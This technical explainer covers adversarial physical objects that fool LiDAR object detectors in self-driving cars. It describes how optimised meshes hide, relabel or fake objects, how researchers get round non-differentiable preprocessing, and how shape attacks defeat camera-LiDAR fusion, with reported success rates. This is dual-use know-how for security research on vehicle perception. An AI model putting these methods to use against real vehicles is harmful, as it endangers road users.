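# Adversarial objects in LiDAR scenes: hiding things, changing their class and other attack goals

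## What a LiDAR detector receives when an object is put in the scene

LiDAR, short for light detection and ranging, measures distance with laser light. Most self-driving cars under development carry at least one LiDAR sensor, and a neural network turns its measurements into a list of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians. An adversarial object is a physical object whose shape has been optimised to cause errors in this network. The network may miss something that is there (hiding), give it the wrong class (relabelling), or detect something that is not there (a false object). Researchers have studied such objects since 2019, mostly in simulation and sometimes with 3D-printed objects, to test how robust the perception software is. Whatever the goal, the object can affect the network only by changing some of the sensor's measurements.

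### From laser pulses to points

A LiDAR sensor fires a short pulse of light in a known direction and measures how long the reflection takes to return. Because the speed of light is constant, this delay gives the distance, which together with the direction locates a point in space. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR sensors, describes this direct timing as the most common technology today. The sensor repeats the measurement across a range of horizontal and vertical angles, and the points from one full sweep form a point cloud. Each point has three coordinates and usually a fourth number, the intensity of the reflected light.

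Much of the attack literature uses the Velodyne HDL-64E, which spins on a car's roof and has 64 channels at different vertical angles. Velodyne's *HDL-64E S3* data sheet lists a row spacing of 0.4°, a column spacing of 0.08° to 0.35°, and 5 to 20 turns per second. The beams fan out, so the gaps between them grow with distance, and 0.4° is about 14 cm at 20 m and 28 cm at 40 m. Nearby objects therefore return hundreds or thousands of points, while distant ones return only a handful.

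### From points to boxes

The detector is the network together with the steps before and after it. It outputs a set of boxes. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes each box by its centre (three coordinates), length, width, height, heading angle on the ground plane, and class, such as car or pedestrian. The detector also gives each box a confidence score and discards boxes that score too low.

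A point cloud is awkward input for a neural network because its points have no particular order and most of the space is empty. Designers have dealt with these problems in three main ways.

Voxel detectors divide space into small 3D cells and compute features for each one. *Semantic-Supervised Spatial-Temporal Fusion for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2025) calls this the most widely adopted approach, particularly for driving.

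Pillar detectors divide only the ground plane into squares, so each cell is a vertical column. In *PointPillars*, Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018) introduced a network that learns a feature vector for each column and arranges the vectors as an image seen from above, which an ordinary image network can process. Their detector processed 62 sweeps per second, compared with 4.4 for VoxelNet, an early voxel design. With columns 16 cm wide, an HDL-64E sweep puts points in only 6,000 to 9,000 of them and leaves about 97% empty.

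Raw-point detectors compute features directly from the points, without a grid. They keep fine geometric detail but usually have to thin out a large cloud before processing it.

*Hi-ALPS* (2025), a robustness comparison of six detectors, also distinguishes one-stage detectors, which predict boxes and classes directly, from two-stage detectors, which propose regions that probably contain an object and then refine each proposal. CenterPoint, presented in *Center Based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, 2021), has two stages. It first finds the centres of objects and estimates their size, orientation and velocity, then corrects those estimates with further features taken from the object. Either kind of detector tends to produce several overlapping candidates for one real car. PointPillars, for instance, compares overlapping boxes at the end and drops the duplicates. An attacker who wants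 a car to vanish has to deal with all the candidates, including those the detector would otherwise have dropped.

### Baidu Apollo 2.0 as an example

In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) attacked version 2.0 of Apollo, an open-source driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu. They believed their work was the first on adversarial objects for such systems. Apollo is a useful example because much of its detector is plain arithmetic around a neural network, so one can follow how it processes an object.

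A map filter first marks which points lie on roads and junctions, so that buildings and trees drop out. The software then lays a grid over the ground. According to Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception* documentation, the default grid has 512 by 512 cells and reaches 60 m from the sensor in each direction, which makes a cell about 23 cm wide. For each cell the software computes eight numbers:

- the maximum height of the points in it
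- the intensity of the highest point
- the mean height
- the mean intensity
- the number of points
- the angle from the sensor to the cell's centre
- the distance from the sensor to the cell's centre
- whether the cell is empty or occupied

The angle and distance depend only on the cell's position, so changing the object's shape can affect at most six of the eight numbers. Two of those six are intensity values, which also depend on the object's material.

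The network takes this grid and predicts several values for every cell. Objectness is the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle. Positiveness is a confidence score for the detection. The other outputs are an offset towards the obstacle's centre, a height, and a probability for each class.

Apollo next groups cells with objectness above 0.5 by following their centre offsets, and each connected group becomes a candidate obstacle. Apollo keeps a candidate only if the mean positiveness of its cells exceeds 0.1 and the candidate contains enough points. Cao and colleagues write that a cluster needs more than three points, whereas according to Apollo's documentation the software removes clusters with fewer than three, so the two accounts differ only on clusters of exactly three. The software then sums each class's probability over the cluster's cells, assigns the class with the largest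 total (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or unknown), and fits a box around the cluster's points.

Finally, a tracker links the boxes from one sweep to boxes from earlier sweeps by comparing position, direction, box size and number of points, and estimates each obstacle's speed. A further step smooths the class over time, so that an obstacle labelled as a vehicle in ten sweeps does not easily become a pedestrian in the eleventh. The tracked obstacles then go to the modules that predict motion, plan a path and control the car. Cao and colleagues optimised against single sweeps without the tracker, so success on one sweep does not establish that the car would drive differently.

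### How an inserted object changes the point cloud

Researchers rarely optimise with a real object, because each attempt would need a new print and a new recording. Instead, they take a recorded sweep and compute what the sensor would have measured with the object present. They represent the object as a mesh, a surface of triangles joined at their corners (vertices). They then use ray casting, which follows each laser beam outwards and finds where it meets the mesh.

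Cao and colleagues recovered the beam directions by drawing a line from the sensor to each recorded point. If a beam strikes the object, the simulation keeps whichever is nearer, the recorded background point or the point on the object. The object thus adds points on its own surface and removes the background points behind it, as a real object would. Reusing recorded beams preserves some of the irregularity of a real sensor, but it leaves out any beam that returned nothing in the recording, perhaps because it went into the sky, since there is no point from which to recover its direction.

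In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) instead generated beams at the sensor's regular angular spacing. They describe the modified scene as the union of the object's points and the original points. Taken literally, a union keeps any background points hidden behind the object, even though a real sensor could not have returned them.

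The following example calculation uses a cube half a metre wide with one face square to the sensor. It assumes a spacing of 0.4° between rows and 0.18° between columns. The column spacing follows from the roughly 2,000 horizontal angles in Cao and colleagues' simulator.

| Distance | Angle the cube spans | Rows × columns | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 1.43° | about 4 × 8 | about 32 |
| 40 m | 0.72° | about 2 × 4 | about 8 |

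The simulator has around 60 vertical angles, which gives about 120,000 beams. At 20 m, the cube intercepts fewer than one in 3,000 of them. At 40 m, it returns eight points, which is not far above Apollo's minimum. These counts are approximate because a small shift can move a row of beams on or off the cube's face, and a different rotation rate changes the number of columns.

### Why an object gives less freedom than editing points

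In many attacks on point-cloud networks, the attacker adds, deletes or shifts points digitally, after the sensor has produced the data. An attacker who may shift 32 points anywhere can choose 96 coordinates, three for each point.

An object gives the attacker much less control than digital edits do. Each of its points must lie on a beam, so the attacker can influence how far along the beam the point falls but cannot move it sideways. The attacker also cannot set these distances independently, because moving one vertex shifts every triangle that meets there and all the points on those triangles. The object can only affect beams that reach it. Tu and colleagues point out that a LiDAR sensor could never produce some edited point clouds, given its fixed angles and the geometry of light. A high success rate for digital edits is therefore weak evidence that an object on a road would succeed.

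In laser spoofing, the attacker creates or removes points by sending pulses at the sensor, without putting an object in the scene. This requires equipment that works against a moving target. Tu and colleagues consider such devices harder to set up and note that it is difficult to keep the false points consistent as the sensor moves. Papers differ on what counts as spoofing. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, include false points made with reflectors, while Guesmi and Shafique list reflective objects separately. Here a reflective object counts as an inserted object, since it is physically in the scene.

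### The optimisation problem

Cheng and colleagues give a general form that covers most of the work on inserted objects:

$$\min_{M}\ \sum_{P \sim \mathcal{D}} L\big(f,\ G(P, M, t)\big)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \Phi(M)=\text{True}$$

- $M$ is the mesh, and its vertex positions are what the optimisation changes.
- $P$ is the point cloud of one scene, drawn from a collection of scenes $\mathcal{D}$.
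- $t$ is the position and orientation of the object.
- $G$ is the insertion step, usually ray casting, which returns the modified point cloud.
- $f$ is the detector.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that falls as the detector's output comes closer to what the attacker wants. For hiding it typically measures the confidence of boxes around the target; other goals need other terms.
- $\Phi$ is a yes-or-no test of whether the mesh could exist as a physical object.

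The sum over scenes penalises shapes that succeed only because of where the beams happened to land in one scene. This can happen because Tu and colleagues' standard mesh has 162 vertices, and so 486 coordinates, far more than the number of beams that strike a half-metre cube at 20 m. Many different shapes would therefore return nearly the same points in a single scene. A shape optimised over many scenes, positions or carrying vehicles is called a universal object.

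### White-box and black-box search

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's internal parameters and usually uses them to compute the gradient of the loss. This gives the direction to move each vertex to lower the loss fastest. The optimiser moves all the vertices a little, inserts the new mesh into the scene, and repeats.

This requires every step from vertex to score to respond smoothly, but Apollo's grid does not. Moving a point within a cell leaves the cell's point count unchanged, so the gradient is zero, and the count jumps when the point crosses the border. Cao and colleagues replaced the hard count with a soft one that shares each point among neighbouring cells according to distance. They found that errors in this approximation could make an object that worked on the approximate detector harder to transfer to the real one, so they refined it. They also checked the results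 on Apollo itself.

A black-box attacker doesn't have the detector's parameters. The attacker can use evolutionary search, which makes many randomly altered copies of a mesh, scores each by running the detector, keeps the best and alters those again. Cheng and colleagues also describe a method that uses a surrogate, a second detector whose parameters the attacker has. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradient to choose each change, and accepts the change only if it lowers the loss on the target detector.

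The attacker in these black-box experiments has more access than the term may suggest. Cao and colleagues' evolutionary search scores its candidates with the same loss as their white-box method, and that loss includes the network's positiveness values, which someone watching a car from the roadside would not have. Tu and colleagues used evolutionary search partly because some of their detectors convert points to occupied-or-empty voxels, which blocks the gradient. On a detector that allowed both methods, evolutionary search and gradients performed similarly. Cao and colleagues had more success with gradients, which also produced visibly smoother objects.

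### Keeping the shape plausible

The test $\Phi$ is hard to write down in a form that an optimiser can use. In practice researchers limit the object's size and add a smoothness penalty to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\,\phi(M)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much attack performance is traded for a smoother surface. Tu and colleagues, and later Cheng and colleagues, define $\phi$ as the sum of the squared distances between each vertex and the average position of its immediate neighbours. A spike increases $\phi$ because its tip lies far from the vertices around it.

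Cao and colleagues penalise the difference between each vertex's movement from the starting shape and its neighbours' movements, plus the size of the movements. Their penalty is zero for an unaltered cube, whereas the other rule penalises the cube's sharp corners.

Neither rule tests whether an object would stand up, survive wind or avoid passing through itself. Cheng and colleagues say that size limits and smoothness do not capture physical feasibility well enough. Both sets of results also concern shape alone, because Cheng and colleagues set reflected intensity to zero throughout their evaluation, and Tu and colleagues chose versions of their detectors that take no intensity input. The material of a printed object on a road also affects how strongly it reflects laser light, and a detector trained with intensity will receive that information too.

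## The attack goals defined, and how success is counted

An attack that uses an inserted object can be classified by its target and the change it is meant to cause in the detector's output. The target can be the inserted object itself, its host (the vehicle or person carrying it), or an empty location. The attack can make a detection box disappear, create one where there is no object, or give one the wrong class, position or size.

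| | Vanish (hiding) | Change class (relabelling) | Appear (false object) | Shift or resize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted object | The detector reports nothing where a crate lies in the lane | The detector reports the crate as a pedestrian | – | The detector places the crate a metre farther away than it is |
| Host | The detector reports nothing where a car with an object on its roof stands | The detector reports that car as a pedestrian | – | The detector reports that car 0.8 m too far forward |
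| Empty place | – | – | The detector reports a full-size car where only a small object stands by the road | – |

The blank cells are combinations that make no sense, since something already present cannot appear and an empty place has no detection to lose. A filled cell means the goal is well defined, whether or not anyone has achieved it. Some attacks target something that is only near the adversarial object, such as a parked car. They fit in the host row because, as with a host, the attacker doesn't change the target's own shape.

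Cao and colleagues named two of these goals in 2019, "hiding object" and "changing label". In both, the attacker shapes the object that the detector is supposed to find, so both belong in the top row. For them, changing a label means making the detector report a class chosen in advance, so an attack aiming for "pedestrian" fails if the detector reports "cyclist".

Tu and colleagues cited both goals a year later and added the goal of hiding a host, a car with the object on its roof. This is a different problem because the car's own surface is unchanged and most of the beams that struck it before still do. The object has to hide the car despite many points that together look like an ordinary car.

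The survey by Guesmi and Shafique lists four goals, which match the four columns: object removal, miscategorisation, object injection and translation. It doesn't separate attacks by which object's detection changes. Translation has its own entry because a displaced box is two errors, a missed object at the true position and a false one at the reported position. In some systems that combine a camera with LiDAR, each camera detection pairs with exactly one LiDAR detection, so a false box necessarily takes the place of a true one. Guesmi and Shafique also count redundant boxes as injection, so a second box over a car that the detector has already found is a false object, even though the car is real.

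Attackers can pursue the same goals without an optimised shape. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for laser spoofing, divides such attacks into point injection, which creates phantom shapes resembling real objects, and point removal. These correspond roughly to false objects and hiding. *Mirage* (2026) describes a backdoor, in which the attacker tampers with a small part of the training data so that the trained detector assigns a chosen class to any object carrying a trigger. Altering 0.5% of the data produced a 73% misclassification rate. The result is relabelling, but the attack requires access to the training data, which someone who can only insert an object doesn't have.

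### Borderline cases

Researchers decide whether an attack has met its goal by comparing the detector's boxes with the ground truth, the boxes they take to be correct. They usually measure the match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap of two boxes divided by the area or volume they cover together. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap.

When a detector reports a car as a pedestrian, the car has been relabelled, because there is still a box in the right place. Many evaluations would nevertheless record a missing car, because a car-only metric cannot match a pedestrian box to a car. Tu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both evaluate only the "Car" class of KITTI, a public driving dataset recorded with the HDL-64E. Success rates from such evaluations may therefore mix hidden cars with relabelled ones, unless the detector can output only the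 car class.

Ignoring the class would not fully solve this. If the detector puts a pedestrian-sized box, 0.8 m by 0.6 m, in the middle of a car 4 m long and 2 m wide, the IoU seen from above is 0.48/8, or 0.06. That is too low to count as a match even in a test based only on overlap.

An obstacle whose class in Apollo changes from "vehicle" to "unknown" still has a box and still goes to the planning software, so it has not been hidden.

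When a detector reports a roadside crate as a car, the result is harder to categorize, because the category depends on the reference used as truth. Cao and colleagues use the detector's original output. In their label experiments, the target classes were those that Apollo had not assigned to the unaltered shape, so a crate that becomes a "vehicle" counts as a label change. In a dataset that labels only road users, the crate has no ground-truth box, so a car reported there counts as a false positive.

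One way to tell a false object from a relabelled one is by the size of the reported box. A half-metre crate inside a 4 m by 2 m box fills 0.25 of 8 square metres, or about 3%, and the rest is empty road, so the detection is best treated as a false object. Apollo, however, fits its boxes around the measured points, so a crate it labels "vehicle" would normally keep a crate-sized box and count as relabelled. The same roadside object could therefore meet different goals on different detectors.

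In *OBJVanish*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for combinations of people and everyday props that detectors fail to report. Their 13 props include a board, and one of the permitted positions is "in front of the body". A large enough board of any shape stops the laser beams from reaching the person. If the detector then reports nobody, the result meets the definition of hiding, but it may only be ordinary occlusion.

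Occlusion alone can produce a high success rate, as Li and colleagues' data show. They placed plain, unoptimised cubes over parts of simulated pedestrians and averaged the success rate over six detectors. The rate was 80.4% when the cubes covered the torso, 78.1% for the feet and 52.3% for the head.

A high success rate for an optimised prop needs to be compared with the rate for a plain prop of similar size in the same position. Cao and colleagues used an unaltered box for this comparison, and Tu and colleagues used the sphere from which their optimisation started. It also matters whether any beams still reach the person, because if none do, no LiDAR detector could report more than the board. If some do, the network missed the person despite having data on them.

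### Mislocalisation and misrecognition

Cheng and colleagues instead divide the problem by which part of the detector's output the attacker tries to spoil. For an object on a car's roof, they define one loss for attacking the detector's ability to find where something is, another for attacking its ability to recognise what it is, and a third that combines the two.

The mislocalisation loss adds up how well the candidate boxes fit the car:

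$$L_{\text{loc}} = \sum_k \text{IoU}(B_k, B_{\text{gt}})$$

Here $B_k$ is the $k$-th candidate box and $B_{\text{gt}}$ is the ground-truth box. The sum covers only candidates whose confidence and IoU both exceed 0.1. The optimiser can lower the sum by making the detector move, stretch, shrink or turn the boxes. The sum does not depend on the class. The direct result belongs in the last column of the grid.

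The misrecognition loss leaves the boxes alone and works on the score:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \sum_k -\log\big(1 - \sigma(s_k)\big)$$

The raw score $s_k$ measures how strongly the network classifies candidate $k$ as a "car", and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The loss is large when that number is close to 1 and falls to zero as the number approaches 0.

The misrecognition formula contains only the score for the car's true class, so it doesn't reward a higher score for "pedestrian" or any other class, even though Cheng and colleagues describe misrecognition as correct localisation with incorrect recognition. Each sigmoid score is also separate from the others, so lowering one doesn't automatically raise another, as it would if the scores had to add up to 1.

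Suppose a detector discards boxes whose highest class score is below 0.4, and it gives a car 0.9 for "car" and 0.05 for "pedestrian". If the attack lowers the "car" score to 0.3 and leaves the "pedestrian" score unchanged, the detector discards the box and the car is hidden.

In fact, Cheng and colleagues present Tu and colleagues' loss as a weighted form of misrecognition:

$$L = \sum_k -\text{IoU}(B_k, B_{\text{gt}})\,\log\big(1 - \sigma(s_k)\big)$$

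So one paper calls the goal of this formula "misrecognition", and the other uses the same formula to make a car "invisible". The IoU is a fixed weight here. It concentrates the attack on the candidate boxes that fit the car best, and moving a box does not improve the objective. Tu and colleagues say they targeted the score instead of the box's position or size because missed detections are the most problematic.

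Cao and colleagues' loss for changing an obstacle's label is designed to lower the score of the original class and raise the score of the chosen one. The detector's confidence that an object is present must also stay high, or the obstacle will go undetected instead of being relabelled.

The combined loss lets both parts vary. One version, which Cheng and colleagues propose for the second stage of two-stage detectors, is simply the product:

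$$L_{\text{comb}} = \sum_k \text{IoU}(B_k, B_{\text{gt}})\,\sigma(s_k)$$

A mesh can lower this by displacing a box, reducing its score, or both. In their tests, the misrecognition losses generally did better than pure mislocalisation, but no single loss was best across detectors. All three losses are meant to stop the detector from correctly finding the car. None of them produces a particular wrong class, so success with any of them is not evidence that an attacker could make the detector label a car as a pedestrian.

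### Four ways of counting a success

The loss guides the optimisation, but researchers usually apply a separate rule when they count successes, and the rules differ a good deal.

In their road test, Cao and colleagues count a sweep as a success if Apollo reports no obstacle around the object's position. They don't specify a distance for "around". The class Apollo assigns doesn't matter, so a crate reported as a pedestrian does not count as hidden.

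Tu and colleagues count a car as hidden if the detector finds it without the roof object but misses it with the object in place. This excludes cars that the detector would have missed anyway. A car counts as found if a reported box has an IoU above 0.7 with the true box, seen from above.

Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector reports no box or if the IoU is below 0.1. They count a detection as successful only if the IoU is above 0.5, so results between 0.1 and 0.5 count as neither. A set of trials could therefore have a detection rate of 30% and an attack success rate of 50%, with the other 20% in neither category. They do not require the detector to have found the person before the prop was added. In their simulations, the six detectors found between 76.4% and 96.3% of unaltered pedestrians, depending on the scene and the detector, so some attacks may count as successful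 on people the detector would have missed anyway.

Cheng and colleagues do not count individual cars at all. They measure the relative fall in average precision:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{p_o - p_a}{p_o}$$

where $p_o$ is the original average precision and $p_a$ the value with the adversarial object. Precision is the share of reported cars that are correct, and recall is the share of real cars that the detector finds. As the confidence threshold falls, recall tends to rise and precision tends to fall, and average precision summarises the whole curve in one number. A reported car is correct here if its IoU exceeds 0.7. PointPillars starts at 77.57% when the boxes are compared in 3D, so a fall to about 58.2% would be an attack success rate of 25%.

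That 25% does not mean that a quarter of the cars vanished, because false detections also lower average precision. Suppose a detector finds all ten cars in a test set but also reports five false ones, each with higher confidence than any real car. Under the usual interpolated calculation, which uses the best precision available at each level of recall or beyond, the false detections lower average precision from 1 to 10/15. The attack success rate is then 33%, even though the detector still finds every car.

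Average precision has the advantage over the other criteria of not depending on a single confidence threshold. The three criteria based on whether a box exists require a chosen threshold, and changing it can change the success rate even if the adversarial object stays the same. For example, a car that scores 0.35 counts as missing if the detector discards boxes below 0.4, but as present if the threshold is 0.3.

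Cheng and colleagues report their results both in 3D and from above, and the two can differ considerably. For upright boxes, the 3D IoU can never be higher than the IoU from above, because any error in height reduces it further. If a detector stretches the height of a car's box from 1.5 m to 2.2 m to include the object on the roof, and gets everything else right, the IoU from above is still 1, but the 3D IoU is 1.5/2.2, or 0.68. At a threshold of 0.7, the car then counts as missed. Some of the attack success measured in 3D could therefore come from boxes that include the object on the roof. Tu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing boxes only from above.

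### A car reported 0.8 m too far forward

A small error in position shows how far apart the criteria are. Take again the car that is 4 m long and 2 m wide, and suppose the detector reports it with the right class, size and heading, but 0.8 m too far forward. The two boxes overlap over 3.2 m of length, which is 6.4 square metres. Together they cover 8 + 8 − 6.4 = 9.6 square metres:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{6.4}{9.6} = 0.67$$

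This value, 0.67, is just below 0.7. If the box was accurate before the attack, Tu and colleagues would count the car as hidden and the attack as successful. By Li and colleagues' criterion the attack has failed, and the car counts as correctly detected because 0.67 is above 0.5. Cao and colleagues would presumably also record a failure, because Apollo would report an obstacle around the target's position. Cheng and colleagues' calculation would count two errors, one real car left unmatched and one false car added. In all four cases the detector has produced the same car-sized box, which covers four fifths of the real car.

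If a predicted box has the right size but is shifted by $d$ along a side of length $a$, its IoU with the true box is $(a-d)/(a+d)$. Solving for $d$ gives the shift at which the IoU falls to each threshold. The last column assumes a person who occupies a square 0.6 m wide.

| IoU threshold | Car, lengthways | Car, sideways | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.71 m | 0.35 m | 0.11 m |
| 0.5 | 1.33 m | 0.67 m | 0.20 m |
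| 0.1 | 3.27 m | 1.64 m | 0.49 m |

For the same target, a threshold of 0.1 is much harder for an attacker to meet than one of 0.7. But Li and colleagues apply the 0.1 threshold to pedestrians, and an error of half a metre is enough to meet it for a person. Tu and colleagues' criterion requires a larger lengthways error before a car counts as hidden.

Tu and colleagues recognise that their success rate depends on the threshold, so they also plot recall over a range of IoU values, which helps distinguish displaced boxes from missing ones. If recall recovers at lower thresholds, the detector still reports many of the cars in slightly wrong places, but if it stays low, the boxes are gone. Their optimisation is also stricter than their success count, because they try to suppress every candidate with an IoU above 0.1. Li and colleagues' optimisation is looser than their count. Their loss penalises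 only boxes above an IoU threshold (they suggest 0.5), so a box displaced to an IoU of 0.3 would escape the penalty but still not count as a success.

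## Hiding the inserted object itself

An object that hides itself has to escape detection through its own shape. Laser beams still reflect off it, so the detector receives points from the object, and the attack works only if the detector discards them. Cao and colleagues' 2019 method, LiDAR-Adv, attempts this against Apollo 2.0. Most of the technical difficulty comes from Apollo's preprocessing, which provides almost no usable gradients for optimising the shape.

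### Soft counts and heights

Apollo assigns each point to one ground cell by rounding its coordinates down, so a cell's point count has no usable gradient. The maximum height has the same problem because it depends only on the highest point in the cell, and moving that point sideways doesn't change the height until the point crosses into another cell.

LiDAR-Adv replaces the rounding with a calculation that changes gradually. It divides each ground cell's column into layers, which turns the grid into small boxes, and shares each point among the eight boxes whose centres surround it. One box's share of a point is

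$$w = (1-d_x)(1-d_y)(1-d_z)$$

where the three distances run from the point to the box's centre, measured in box widths. A point that lies 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 widths from the centre of its own box gives that box a share of 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.448, and the seven neighbours receive the rest. Adding up the shares gives a soft count, which rises or falls a little whenever a point moves.

The mean height is the average of the layers' heights, weighted by each layer's soft count. The maximum height is the height of the highest layer with a soft count above zero. "Above zero" is again a yes-or-no test, so the optimiser uses the true answer when it runs the network and the soft count when it computes the gradient.

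The soft count in the example is inaccurate because Apollo would give the box a full point, not 0.448. Cao and colleagues reduced the error by replacing the plain distance with a steep S-shaped curve. If the curve switches at the edge of the box and has their chosen steepness of 20, the box's share in the example rises above 0.999. But a point well inside its box then has almost no gradient again. At 0.3 widths from the centre, the curve's slope is about 0.013, compared with 1 for the plain distance. Their final version blends a steep curve with a linear term, using a weight to set the trade-off between accuracy and a usable gradient.

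### Lowering positiveness

The hiding loss itself is simple. It adds up positiveness, the network's confidence score for a detection, over the cells in the object's box:

$$L_{\text{hide}} = \sum_c A_c\,\text{pos}_c$$

Here $A_c$ is 1 for cells inside the box and 0 elsewhere. The attack targets positiveness because Apollo discards any cluster whose mean positiveness is 0.1 or less. The optimiser therefore doesn't have to make the network score every cell as empty. A 50 cm object covers at most about nine of Apollo's 23 cm cells. If one of nine cells still scores 0.6 and the other eight score 0.03, the mean is 0.093 and the object disappears from the output.

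### Results in simulation

Cao and colleagues started from cubes of two sizes and tested each at 45 combinations of position and orientation. They compared the gradient method with evolutionary search.

| Method | 50 cm object hidden | 75 cm object hidden |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR-Adv (gradient) | 32 of 45 (71%) | 23 of 45 (51%) |
| Evolutionary search | 28 of 45 (62%) | 16 of 45 (36%) |

The gradient method did better at both sizes, but only by four and seven trials out of 45, differences that chance could plausibly produce. Size had a clearer effect. A 75 cm cube has 2.25 times the face area of a 50 cm cube and so returns about 2.25 times as many points, which probably makes it harder to hide. The survey *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gives the hiding attack's success rate as 71% and omits the 51%.

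A real object keeps one shape while a car moves past it, so the next experiment optimised a single universal shape over many placements. These varied the position by up to 50 cm and the angle by up to 5°. In two sets of trials the object stayed hidden in 41 and 43 of the 45 placements used in the optimisation. It also did well in placements the optimiser had not used:

| New placement | First set | Second set |
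|---|---|---|
| Position off by 0–50 cm | 96 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| Position off by 50–100 cm | 91 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Angle off by 0–5° | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Angle off by 0–10° | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

These rates are higher than those in the earlier test, though one might expect a shape to do worse when it has to work everywhere. Cao and colleagues note that some results at unseen placements were better than those at the optimised ones, but they don't explain the gap between the two experiments.

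The range of placements is also narrow. A car at 36 km/h covers about a metre during one sweep of a sensor that turns 10 times per second. The simulated tests therefore show that the shape tolerates small errors in placement, but they provide little evidence about whether it stays hidden throughout an approach from 40 m away.

### The drive-by test

For a physical test, Cao and colleagues 3D-printed the universal object at full size, put it on a road and drove past it in a car carrying an HDL-64E. When they ran Apollo's detector on the recordings, it found nothing around the object's position in any of 36 frames (single sweeps). They repeated the drive with a plain box of the same size in the same place, and the detector found it in 12 of 18 frames. The frame counts differ because the car drove at different speeds. The project page, *LiDAR-Adv*, has videos with the object in the middle of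 the road and on the right.

The detector missed the plain box in a third of its frames, so it would probably have missed any object of that size some of the time. It is therefore fairer to describe the 36 misses out of 36 as a drop in the detection rate from 67% to zero than as a success rate of 100%. A run of 36 misses at the box's miss rate would be next to impossible if the frames were independent, but they aren't, because consecutive sweeps show the same object from nearly the same place. The sample is closer to a few drives than to 54 separate trials.

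The control accounts for size and location, but not for other differences. Apollo's network also uses reflected intensity, and a printed object may reflect laser light differently from a box. A printed object with an irregular but unoptimised shape would have separated the effect of the optimised shape from the effects of the material and of irregularity in general.

Two years later, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), much the same team, ran a larger version of the test in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. They drove around a 75 cm cube and its adversarial counterpart with the same type of sensor, this time using the LiDAR network from Apollo 2.5. The network detected the plain cube in 84 of 99 frames (85%) and the adversarial one in 1 of 108. This control was much better than the one in 2019 and the drop in detection was just as steep, so the 2019 result was probably not just due to its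 weak baseline. The evidence is still limited to box-sized objects, closely related software and one sensor model. Humans drove the cars in both tests, so neither shows what Apollo would have done if it had been driving.

### One shape for two sensors

Most self-driving systems also use cameras, which engineers often treat as protection against attacks on a single sensor. If the LiDAR detector misses a crate, the camera may still find it. This protection works only if at least one sensor detects the object, and Cao, Wang and colleagues set out to defeat both at once.

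Few ways of altering an object affect both the camera and the LiDAR. Stickers and paint change the camera image but barely change the measured distances, while laser pulses aimed at the LiDAR have no established effect on camera detectors. Shape affects both sensors because it determines where the LiDAR beams land and how the object's outline and shading appear in the image. The attack, MSF-ADV, therefore changes only the object's shape.

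In each round, the optimiser computes a point cloud and a camera image of the same mesh. A calibration matrix, which records how the camera sits relative to the LiDAR, keeps the object in the same place in both. The optimiser then adds the two detectors' confidence scores for the object and moves the vertices to lower the sum:

$$L = \text{conf}_{\text{LiDAR}} + \text{conf}_{\text{camera}}$$

It averages this loss over random shifts and rotations, adds a penalty for rough surfaces, and limits how far each vertex may move from its position on a normal object. In the main experiments, the limit is 2 cm along each axis. It also uses the soft counts from LiDAR-Adv, with the steep curve, and the attack was more sensitive to the curve's steepness than to any other setting.

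Adding the two scores makes sense for systems with rule-based fusion, where each network produces its own detections and hand-written rules combine them. If neither network detects the object, no rule can recover it. In the systems tested, the attack makes each network fail separately, although the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) says it exploits the alignment between the two sensors' data.

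The attack targeted the LiDAR networks from Apollo 2.5 and 5.5, Apollo 5.5's camera network, and YOLO v3, an image detector included in the open-source driving platform Autoware.AI. Each LiDAR network was paired with each image network, making four pairs. For each type of object, the experiment used 100 KITTI scenes in which the pair always detected the normal version placed 7 m ahead, roughly the braking distance at 25 mph. An attack counted as successful only if both networks missed the object. This criterion is strict because some fusion rules might also drop an object that only one sensor had found.

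| Object | Height or longest side | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 1.0 m | 100% on both pairs tested |
| Bench | 1.5 m | 100% on both pairs tested |
| Child's toy car | 1.6 m | 91% to 97% on four pairs |

The lowest success rate, 91%, was against the pair of Apollo 5.5 networks. The LiDAR network in that pair has 65% more trainable parameters than the one in Apollo 2.5, so a larger, newer network from the same developer reduced the attack's success only slightly. Toy cars optimised for one pair also worked against the other pairs about 75% of the time.

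The 2019 drive-by test left open whether any battered object would also go undetected. Random dents of about the same average depth hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so irregularity alone explains little of the 100% success rate. Evolutionary search under the same 2 cm limit reached 9%. It had done far better against Apollo 2.0, probably because it had to fool only one network there, without such a tight limit on the shape.

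Even smaller changes often worked, with a success rate on the cone of 93% at a limit of 1 cm and 76% at 0.5 cm. These figures come from simulation, and a real sensor probably would not register such fine detail reliably. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, in *AE-Morpher*, point out that neighbouring beams spaced 0.2° apart are 17.5 cm apart at 50 m. If a surface has bumps narrower than that gap, a slight movement of the car makes the beams hit different parts of them and return different points. They accept that averaging over random placements, as MSF-ADV does, can help, but say researchers have shown this mainly for small objects such as cones and boxes.

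MSF-ADV partly answers this objection by testing at different distances. With the averaging, success stayed above 95% in each of three ranges between 5 and 35 m, compared with about 80% without it. But at 30 m the rows of an HDL-64E are about 21 cm apart, so only about five of them cross a one-metre cone. MSF-ADV doesn't report results by distance for the normal cone, so some of the successes at long range may be cones the detector would have missed anyway.

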